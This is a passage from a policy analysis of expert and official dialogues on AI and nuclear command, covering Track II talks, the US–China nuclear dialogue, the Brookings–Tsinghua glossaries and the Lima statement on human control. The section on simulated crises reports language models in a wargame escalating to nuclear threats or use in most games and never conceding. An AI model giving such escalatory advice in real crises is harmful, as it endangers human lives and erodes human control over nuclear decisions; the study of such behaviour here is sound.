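Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, would allow AI a slightly larger role. Their rule for nuclear operations is "suggestion, not action", meaning that software may advise but not decide. They distinguish automation, which reacts in a fixed way, from autonomy, in which a system interprets what it finds and offers a conclusion. The Soviet Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack, was automated. An autonomous system worries them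 more because it takes over some of the interpretation people used to do.

Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat think restraining autonomy in conventional war may even be counterproductive, because a force that delays can lose the initiative. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning about entanglement. If a target cannot tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one, a faster conventional attack also leaves it less time to find out.

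They expect no automation of India's nuclear command in the short to medium term, because of political and military priorities, limited resources and a young defence AI industry. None of these commits India to avoiding automation, and its resources at least are likely to grow. Patil once worked in the secretariat of India's National Security Council, so the judgment deserves some weight, but the paper quotes no official policy to support it.

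Patil and Rawat also overstate the extent of international agreement. They write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference endorsed human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The quoted words come from a 2022 working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted to the conference. The three governments made the commitment for themselves, and the conference did not adopt it.

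### The China–Europe dialogue

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four meetings in 2024 and 2025. Participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. According to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they first sorted risks into categories, then worked through scenarios, and ended with confidence-building measures.

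The experts settled on four categories of risk. Technical weaknesses include bias, opacity and corrupted training data. Human factors include overreliance on a machine's recommendations. Operational risks arise when a system misreads a situation or deepfakes inflame one. The last category is strategic instability, where AI makes force easier to use and deepens mistrust. The categories overlap, but they gave people from different professions a common list to work from.

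One scenario concerned the use of AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict and who is accountable for unintended harm. In the other, a military decision-support system misidentified a civilian ship at sea. The published summary only outlines the maritime scenario, but some invented figures can illustrate how it could unfold.

Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through a strait in a week and two of them are hostile. Software that correctly flags 99 per cent of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones will probably flag both hostile vessels and about ten civilian ones. Five out of six alarms will be wrong, although the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy. The software may do worse with local fishing boats if its developers trained it on traffic elsewhere.

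Suppose software alerts a patrol officer to a fishing boat. An officer who knows what proportion of these alarms are false will look for other evidence, but one who knows only the software's advertised accuracy may fire a warning shot, or worse. The coastguard may have the boat on its register, but the navy has no quick way to check. The boat's home government sees an attack on its citizens and has no agreed channel for finding out that software was involved. It sends a warship, and the mistake leads to a confrontation between the two states.

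The participants' proposed remedies roughly follow the order of these steps. They wanted to deal first with bias, reliability, and misunderstandings about each side's technical approach. States would then exchange information about risks and tell each other promptly about incidents. Participants also thought that states should deliberately slow AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgment. False alarms are an even greater problem for missile warning, because nuclear attacks are so much rarer than hostile ships that almost any alarm will be false.

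The method works well for narrowing a general fear to a particular failure, but the results are much less specific. The summary includes no proposals for what an incident notice should contain, who should receive it or how quickly. It also does not mention nuclear weapons, although Tianjiao Jiang, a Fudan University scholar who has taken part in several Track Two dialogues, reports that some China–Europe dialogues discuss human control over them.

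The experts had agreed in general terms, and they had at least one plausible route to officials through CISS, which does research for China's foreign ministry, among others. But participants were still recommending that defence and foreign-policy officials attend future meetings as observers, which suggests that the organisers had not yet made this regular practice.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

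Su and colleagues relied on the same 2024 experiment as Patil and Rawat for evidence that AI favours escalation. Chinese experts can now cite a newer one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three commercial language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

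On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers.

Understanding the results requires knowing the scoring, which gave territory to the side that chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A large enough lead won the game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, also built in accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and the opponent did not learn that the escalation was unintended.

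At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models differed considerably:

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the tactical-use threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

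All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme actions, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne's 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which either side crossed the threshold at least once. It seems to count threats of strategic attack, which rank above tactical use on the scale, so a game could qualify without a nuclear explosion. The figure's meaning changed as it spread. A King's College London press release said the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, wrote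 that advanced models tended to choose the use of nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much lower numbers by giving models single multiple-choice problems instead of a long game. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, four American and four Chinese. In the escalation problems, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of answers. No model chose nuclear use itself in more than 1.9 per cent of answers.

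Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would still be used at least once in about 45 per cent of games. Deadlines and a scoring system that rewarded escalation could account for much of the rest.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about real command systems. Payne's models had no sensors to interpret, no advisers and no human superior. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A military decision-support system would more likely summarise intelligence or compare plans, and developers could train and restrict it for that job.

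The experiments show that a model's advice can depend heavily on how someone puts the question. GPT-5.2 looked cautious until Payne gave it a deadline. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation problem to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Because a single reassuring answer proves very little, anyone testing such software for a headquarters would need to vary the time pressure and repeat each question many times.

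### Where the experts agree and differ

Experts from all these countries want humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and nearly all fear that AI will leave too little time to decide well. They also mostly accept that AI in conventional forces can create nuclear danger. Official positions have also moved toward human control. In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control "in some form". Some of the increase may come from a more generous way of counting.

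They disagree more about the purpose of human control. Jiang sees it as a way to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's absolute control. Su and colleagues worry more about whether leaders can still exercise independent judgment. This is a difference of emphasis, since Jiang also wants software that people can interpret, and the Chinese participants in the European dialogue agreed that overreliance on machines is a risk.

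Chinese experts also put more of the blame on American policy. According to Jiang, Beijing sees the threat as coming less from new technology than from the unilateral behaviour of particular countries. Some Chinese experts argue that a promise of no first use simplifies nuclear command and removes much of the time pressure. The argument has some force, because a state that will only retaliate has less need to decide in minutes. But it depends on the state's weapons surviving an attack, and concerns about AI are unlikely to lead American planners to adopt the promise.

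Indian experts are also attached to no first use, but they differ on whether AI should advise leaders. Sethi would consider banning it from generating options, while Patil and Rawat would accept its suggestions. The Pakistani analysts whom Su and colleagues cite worry more about India's lead in missile defence, satellites and precision weapons. In their view, keeping a human in India's nuclear command would not solve the main problem.

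South Korea has no nuclear weapons but is quickly adopting military AI alongside a nuclear-armed ally. In a paper for APLN, Suon Choi recommends that Seoul and Washington agree on safeguards and design their systems to calm a crisis. Choi also hopes South Korea can use its standing in AI to help set international standards that put indirect pressure on North Korea. That may be optimistic, given how little North Korea has cared about other international nuclear standards.

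### What the experts do not know

Jiang acknowledges that unclassified technical analysis remains insufficient and that academics know little about how far armed forces already use AI, which makes it difficult to say what meaningful human control would require. Official publications don't provide that information. SIPRI (2026) found that India's official releases on military AI mostly concern uncrewed systems for border security, disaster relief and conventional warfare, while retired officers and academics discuss the nuclear risks.

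Engineers have had a small part in most of this work. Technology companies took part in the China–Europe dialogue, and four of the seven people who built the nuclear benchmark work at Scale AI. But policy specialists wrote SIPRI's 2025 report and the papers by Sethi, Jiang, and Patil and Rawat, and their technical descriptions are sometimes imprecise. Sethi, for example, treats quantum computers that could break encryption as an advance in AI, though they are a separate technology with a different timetable. An engineer would also ask which kind of software a warning refers to, since a program that classifies radar signals and a chatbot fail in different ways.

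The people who operate warning and command systems are even harder to include. Retired generals can describe doctrine, but serving watch officers know how often false alarms appear on their screens and how crews respond. Secrecy rules would prevent most of these officers from sharing this with foreigners, but the organisers could ask each side to consult its own operators privately and bring back general lessons.

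North Korea is the largest gap in participation. It took no part in the China–Europe dialogue, and the Pugwash working group spent part of its session on how to bring it into any talks. One proposal was to call a new regional forum "3+3" to avoid association with the failed six-party talks. For now, outsiders have to guess how North Korea would behave, and AI models may have learned those guesses. Seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

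## The US–China nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019

Most expert work on AI and nuclear weapons is too recent for anyone to know whether governments will act on it. An older dialogue on nuclear policy between American and Chinese experts is easier to judge. It ran for fifteen years without leading to official talks, which had been its American sponsors' main hope, although the participants learned a good deal from each other.

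### Design and funding

The idea for the dialogue came from an informal roundtable that Bates Gill, an American China specialist, held in Beijing in 2002. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, wanted the US and Chinese militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and the Pentagon agreed to pay for regular meetings. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) records 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, provided nearly all the money, spending about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

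Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, ran the American side for most of that time, together with the Naval Postgraduate School. Its two main Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the People's Liberation Army, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has ties to the foreign ministry. Serving officials and officers from both countries attended in a private capacity, which made this a Track 1.5 dialogue. The American organisers consulted the State and Defense departments before each meeting and briefed them afterwards. The dialogue was therefore designed to get its results to officials, which many dialogues struggle to do.

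### What the participants learned

The fullest account of the results is Santoro and Gromoll's *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). David Santoro helped to organise the dialogue, Robert Gromoll attended many meetings as a State Department official, and the agency that had funded the meetings also sponsored their review. These ties give readers some reason to discount their praise for the dialogue, but less reason to discount their admission that it failed in its main aim.

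By their account, building confidence took three to five years. Chinese participants came to the early meetings with prepared talking points, especially on Taiwan. By the late 2000s they were disagreeing with one another in front of the Americans.

The participants took four to five years to agree on what basic terms meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail. When Americans spoke of strengthening deterrence, they meant discouraging an attack, but they seemed to be announcing a plan to coerce China. Americans applied "strategic stability" only to the nuclear balance, while the Chinese took it to cover the whole relationship, including China's place in the world. Some wondered whether Americans who wanted stability wanted to stop China's rise.

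Officers from China's nuclear missile force, now called the Rocket Force, did not attend for the first few years. From 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers, and serving officers joined the retired ones. Americans had almost no other way to meet officers from the force.

These contacts gave the Americans information that China did not publish. In 2008 they learned that a high-level review in Beijing had considered whether China could keep its no-first-use policy if American conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces. China's leaders had kept the policy and decided to improve the quality of the arsenal before greatly increasing its size.

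The dialogue's most valuable discovery may have been a disagreement about satellites. Chinese participants argued that destroying American satellites early in a war would de-escalate it, because American forces depend on them and would have to back off. The Americans replied that this would be highly escalatory and could justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. Such a misjudgment could turn a conventional war nuclear, and $230,000 is a small price for discovering it. But neither Roberts nor Santoro and Gromoll report that either military changed its plans afterwards.

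Explaining a danger did not always persuade the other side to reduce it. When Americans objected that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites, the Chinese answered that the objection made them more confident in the arrangement. If this entanglement made an American attack less likely, China had little reason to end it.

Knowing the experts also did not help predict what their leaders would do. Chinese participants had stressed that China would not seek as many warheads as the United States. In June 2021, outside analysts reported that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert. The construction is compatible with that promise but fits badly with the earlier preference for quality over numbers. The participants may have accurately described a policy that their leaders later changed.

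### Why official talks did not follow

American and Chinese leaders had tried to start official nuclear talks before the dialogue began, and they tried again during it and after it. Roberts's volume and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) together give the following sequence:

| Year | Opening | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed to a high-level nuclear dialogue | China proved reluctant to hold it |
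| 2006 | Presidents Bush and Hu agreed to start an official nuclear dialogue | Planned talks between the two nuclear commanders never began |
| 2008 | Defence officials held one expert meeting at the Pentagon | China put off the second after an American decision to sell arms to Taiwan |
| About 2011 | The Obama administration proposed regular talks on strategic stability | China did not accept |
| 2023 | Arms control officials met in Washington | China did not follow up, citing American arms for Taiwan |

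Santoro and Gromoll write that China never honoured the 2006 commitment. But Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who wrote a chapter for Roberts's volume, presents the 2008 meeting as a partial response to American requests. No regular official dialogue followed.

China's reasons for avoiding official talks were fairly consistent. Its arsenal was much smaller, and it regarded secrecy about numbers and locations as protection against a first strike. Official talks would bring pressure to reveal both. Chinese participants also said they did not want nuclear weapons to become central to the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. They repeatedly said China would talk "when the conditions are ripe", but did not explain what the conditions were.

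Americans wanted official talks because China published so little that planners in Washington tended to assume the worst. They also wanted answers from people with the authority to give them. But they had little to offer in return. In almost every session, the Chinese asked the United States to accept *mutual vulnerability*, meaning that each country could always retaliate against the other and neither would try to change that. Senior Americans admitted at the meetings that this was already a fact, but said no president could acknowledge it publicly because Congress and allies such as Japan would object. Official talks must have looked to Beijing like a request to give up secrets in exchange for assurances it did not believe.

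Many Chinese experts nevertheless came to favour official talks. After Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, California, in 2013, several said they would recommend accepting the American offer. Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected the seemingly unanimous advice of its specialists. One Chinese participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

Soviet leaders had reasons besides their scientists' advice to want a treaty on missile defence, but Chinese leaders had no comparable reason to want talks.

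The experts could also have produced more that officials could use. Santoro concedes in a later reassessment, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), that participants mostly explained their countries' positions and seldom tried to solve problems. Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador who took part, gives missile defence as an example. Each side briefed the other on whether American interceptors threatened China's deterrent, but they never followed this with a joint study.

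### Did the unofficial channel replace an official one?

After years of American requests for official talks, the Chinese side began to argue that such talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue. The Americans strongly disagreed and warned that they might stop funding the dialogue.

The charge that Track Two can substitute for Track One is plausible because unofficial talks can provide some of the same benefits with fewer political drawbacks. The best example involves THAAD, an American missile defence system planned for South Korea. China feared that the system's radar could track Chinese missiles. It declined an official technical briefing, but Chinese participants were then briefed at the unofficial dialogue and asked detailed questions.

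Withholding such briefings worked no better. After publishing a review of its nuclear policy in 2010, the United States would give China the detailed briefing only through official channels, and China declined that as well. Refusing to explain the policy gave Washington little leverage because most of what Americans could explain was already in public documents.

The timing of the failed openings is stronger evidence. China was reluctant in 1997, seven years before the dialogue began, and failed to follow up in 2023, four years after the dialogue's last meeting. Officials also held a few nuclear meetings while the dialogue was running, including the one in 2008. If the unofficial channel had been the main obstacle, closing it should have made official talks more likely. The dialogue probably gave China an excuse, but China would almost certainly have refused official talks without it.

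In 2018 China postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the army's weapons procurement department and its head, and no Rocket Force officers attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency suspended the dialogue that year, gave the Chinese until March 2020 to arrange another Beijing meeting, and then ended its support. It told them that their organisers had been unresponsive, that their delegations had become less senior, and that China's growing and secretive arsenal required official talks, which the dialogue had failed to produce. Roberts adds that Washington felt it had to carry out its threat to close the dialogue. Yao attributes the closure to the wider collapse in US–China relations, and notes that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that some faced harassment at American airports.

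One hint that the pressure might be working came at an online workshop in September 2020, where senior Chinese experts described a new willingness in Beijing to talk "on any topic". One said that the government had asked think tanks to suggest subjects. But they also described continuing opposition, and the Trump administration was pressing China to join arms control talks at the same time, so the closure may have had nothing to do with the new willingness. The closure did mean that the United States gave up its main regular contact with Chinese nuclear experts shortly before the new silos came to light. Further meetings might not have explained the silos, since the officers who knew most had already stopped coming.

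In his 2022 paper, Santoro argues that unofficial talks should be "neither sideshows to, nor substitutes for" official ones, and that restarting them without official talks as the goal would be almost pointless. The second claim seems too strict. His own review gives good reasons for meeting even when official talks are out of reach, including the misunderstanding about satellites. Chinese experts made a similar point in 2020, when they complained that an unrealistic American hope had cut off a useful exchange.

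### Contacts since 2019

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first arms control talks in nearly five years. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, notes that they announced no specific result and no date for another meeting. The talks took place nine days before a summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi, which suggests that the summit did more to prompt them than any expert dialogue.

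Unofficial nuclear talks resumed in March 2024, when about half a dozen American scholars and former officials spent two days in a Shanghai hotel with Chinese scholars and former army officers. Santoro organised the American side. According to Reuters' *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024), the Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese said it would not, and that they were absolutely convinced China could win without nuclear weapons. This answer is only partly reassuring, because the Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing. The State Department, which did not take part, said such talks could be beneficial but could not replace formal negotiations with people who can speak with authority.

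Another group met in July 2025. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Harvard project organised the talks with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and the American delegation briefed two State Department offices on its return. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) lists the participants' suggestions, including advance notice of missile launches and discussion of the responsible use of new technologies. Chinese participants said that China now regarded its existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence. NTI led a further unofficial meeting in Beijing in November 2026, on safeguards against accidental nuclear use.

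Official contacts have also increased. American officials said in September 2026 that they had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and about an American claim that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Senior Chinese officials denied a report that China had proposed such visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit that November, Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

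There is little sign that unofficial dialogue caused any of this. President Donald Trump apparently insisted on discussing nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, and the quiet talks partly concerned an American accusation. Chinese experts had long argued that confidence between the two countries has to start with the leaders, and these events fit that view better than the American hope of building it from below. The dialogue may still help if negotiations begin, because China now has many more specialists who know the concepts and their American counterparts.

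### Uptake, and the problem of vocabulary for AI

The proposal for official talks reached the stage of uptake at which officials hear an idea, but went no further. Experts from both countries supported it, but Chinese leaders heard their advice and rejected it. Governments had publicly promised nuclear talks in 1997 and 2006, but the first promise came before the dialogue and neither produced a lasting procedure. The meetings of 2008 and 2023 created no channel that officials had to use again.

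Work on vocabulary made more progress, though partly through other groups. Scientists from the two countries published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council later produced their own official glossary, under Chinese leadership. This sequence is consistent with ideas passing from experts to governments, but Santoro does not claim that the first glossary led to the second. He also notes that experts still disagreed about some terms after defining them.

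Participants discussed AI too little to agree on terms for it. Yao lists AI among the topics discussed, while Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, recalls that AI and most other new technologies got little or no attention. American and Chinese experts have since compiled a separate glossary of AI terms.

Four or five years may be too long to spend defining terms for military AI. "Deterrence" had been a settled term in American strategy for decades when the Chinese first objected to it. But a group that began defining military AI terms in 2019 would have finished after large language models had changed what those terms needed to cover.

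Starting from particular cases and letting the definitions follow would be quicker. Experts could ask whether a commander is still in control if software has hidden warnings it classified as false. The nuclear dialogue offers some support for this approach. Its Chinese participants spoke most freely in small groups and simulated crises, and they accepted a nuclear crisis exercise more easily when it involved invented countries, or India and Pakistan. The misunderstanding about satellites also emerged when people discussed what they would do in a war, and a glossary would not have revealed it.

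## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the 2024 statement on human control

Supporters of Track Two most often cite the dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University as proof that unofficial talks can work. In April 2024 its organisers reported that the American and Chinese participants agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed almost the same principle. But American officials had sought such a commitment since 2023, and they had their own channel to Beijing.

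### How the experts worked

In July 2019 CISS, Tsinghua's security studies centre, held a session on AI at a forum it hosted. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, the centre's chair and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about talks between experts from the two countries. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled this in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States*, a Brookings webinar in January 2025 at which the organisers looked back on the project. The two teams first met in October 2019.

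Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the webinar that people in both capitals were then talking about an AI arms race, but their governments hardly communicated about it. He feared that each country would build up its forces because it had misjudged the other. He also hoped that any norms the two leading powers agreed on would spread to other states, as he thought nuclear norms had.

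Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the April 2024 Brookings article that set out the experts' view. The first round was in Beijing, but the teams usually met in neutral countries, and they moved online during the pandemic. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026. Because the funding was private, the Pentagon could not end this dialogue as it had ended the older nuclear one.

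Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China doesn't know about these failures and will rush unreliable weapons into service, they have a reason to cut their own testing to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the failures accurately gives them less reason to do so.

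The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, wrote many of them so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. Even the first set included nuclear use. In later games, Americans and Chinese played together on mixed teams and studied how an AI error in a conventional war might escalate. The Chinese participants also wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider found that she could tell what each side feared most from the subjects it chose.

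The experts kept their discussions confidential for over a year, until Fu and Allen (2020) published their first shared views in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings at the time. Both teams wanted AI-enabled weapons to comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and Fu urged the two governments to start official talks. Neither Fu nor Allen proposed a rule for nuclear launch decisions.

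By April 2024 the experts had also agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The organisers' accounts give no date for this agreement, so the experts may have reached it before or after the United States adopted a similar policy in 2022.

### Two glossaries and the meaning of control

Early in the dialogue, participants noticed they lacked shared definitions. Xiao said the official nuclear glossary of the five permanent Security Council members, which had taken ten years, encouraged them to do something about it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams chose an easier method. Each wrote its own glossary, drawing on its government's publications where it could, and readers could compare the two. The teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024 and published in August.

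The term "meaningful human control" shows why this was useful. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) lists three components: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision, has enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and is properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is "not an official military term". The Chinese experts understand it to mean that humans confirm what the system does at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, so that the attack does not depend exclusively on the machine's judgment.

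A targeting system might identify a ship as hostile and prompt an officer to confirm the target, then to approve firing. The officer sees only the word "hostile" and a confidence score, and approves both times within a few seconds. Under the American definition this is not meaningful control, because the officer can't tell whether the attack is lawful. Under the Chinese definition it might be, since a human confirmed at both points and the definition does not specify what that person has to know. A Chinese lawyer could still object that an officer with so little information is relying exclusively on the machine. The two governments could therefore promise meaningful human control in the same words but build quite different systems.

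The two teams are closer than these entries suggest. A separate Chinese entry on "controllability" requires humans to be able to supervise, suspend or stop an AI system, and to apply their judgment both when developing it and when using it. The American definition isn't official either. The American experts took it from a primer by two scholars, while the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

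The two sides differ more over autonomous weapons. The American glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary repeats the government's position that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns to behave in ways that humans did not predict. A drone that hunts for radars by itself but has a recall button is therefore autonomous under the American definition but falls outside China's proposed ban. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so China would give up very little under the ban.

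The Chinese working group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at the National Defense University. These four members gave the dialogue a possible route into the Chinese armed forces, although nobody has shown that the glossary reached the military through them.

### From Woodside to Lima

The official and unofficial efforts overlapped:

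| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The US nuclear policy review promises to keep a human in the loop |
| June 2023 | The White House says it will seek a global accord on AI and nuclear use |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside, California, to hold official AI talks |
| April 2024 | The Brookings and Tsinghua experts' view on nuclear decisions appears in print |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
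| August 2024 | The two teams publish their glossaries |
| September 2024 | China declines to endorse a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use in Lima |
| January 2025 | The dialogue's organisers link their work to the Lima statement |

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the American goal in a June 2023 speech. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* describes a proposed accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. Before the Woodside summit that November, newspapers reported that Biden and Xi were close to a pledge. The presidents agreed only to official talks on AI in general, and Sullivan was to continue discussing nuclear command with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

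Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after Woodside, suggests why China held back. The United States had already made the commitment by itself, so it was offering nothing new in exchange. China may also have shown reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Sullivan later described a similar reaction, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

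The official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to The Japan Times (2024), about nine officials from each side met for seven hours and stressed that they all wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese diplomats, Communist Party foreign affairs staff and officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. It names no defence ministry on either side, so if the list is complete, neither delegation represented the people who run nuclear forces.

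The meeting went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that Beijing publicly complained of "restrictions and pressure" and Washington of China's "misuse of AI". Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the talks "shambolic" on a 2026 Brookings podcast and said that both governments had neglected the diplomatic groundwork and arrived with different expectations.

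The American experts could probably have warned their government about one of these problems. Hass said at the 2025 webinar that the Chinese participants had been more sceptical than the Americans that AI would soon, or ever, match human abilities in general. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, thought that current methods would not get there. Americans who had attended many rounds presumably knew by May 2024 that Chinese officials might not share their fear of runaway AI. Either the people planning the Geneva talks did not hear this, or they went ahead regardless. In both cases, ideas and information were not moving easily from the dialogue into government a few months before Lima.

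The Biden administration held no second round, but it returned to the nuclear question through Sullivan and Wang. Sullivan said at a press conference in Beijing that he had met Wang four times since May 2023 (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). A senior official later told reporters that the administration had been working towards the Lima summit since Sullivan's Beijing visit (White House, 2024).

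### What the presidents agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It was the first time the two countries had made such a statement together.

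The two governments published separate accounts instead of signing a joint document, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints them side by side. China's first account includes the sentence about nuclear weapons but not the one about military AI, which appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published the next day. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds "instead of AI" after "human control". The versions are close enough that neither government could plausibly deny agreeing to the nuclear principle.

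But neither government defined "control" or "decision". Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a system that will automatically launch missiles if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. A human has made a decision, perhaps hours in advance, but software will determine whether the attack has happened and when to respond. Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether this system is under human control, and the Lima wording would support either position.

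The 2024 statement also does not limit AI in missile warning or decision support. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is far more than they promised. Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher who helped write the centre's glossary, argues in the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications would be unrealistic. He calls the Lima consensus a clear red line, but wants the two countries to divide nuclear decision-making into steps and look for the risks in each.

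The presidents did not arrange any verification, information exchange or further meeting on the subject, and they did not require their armed forces to change anything. Sullivan (2026) acknowledges in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that verification would have been difficult.

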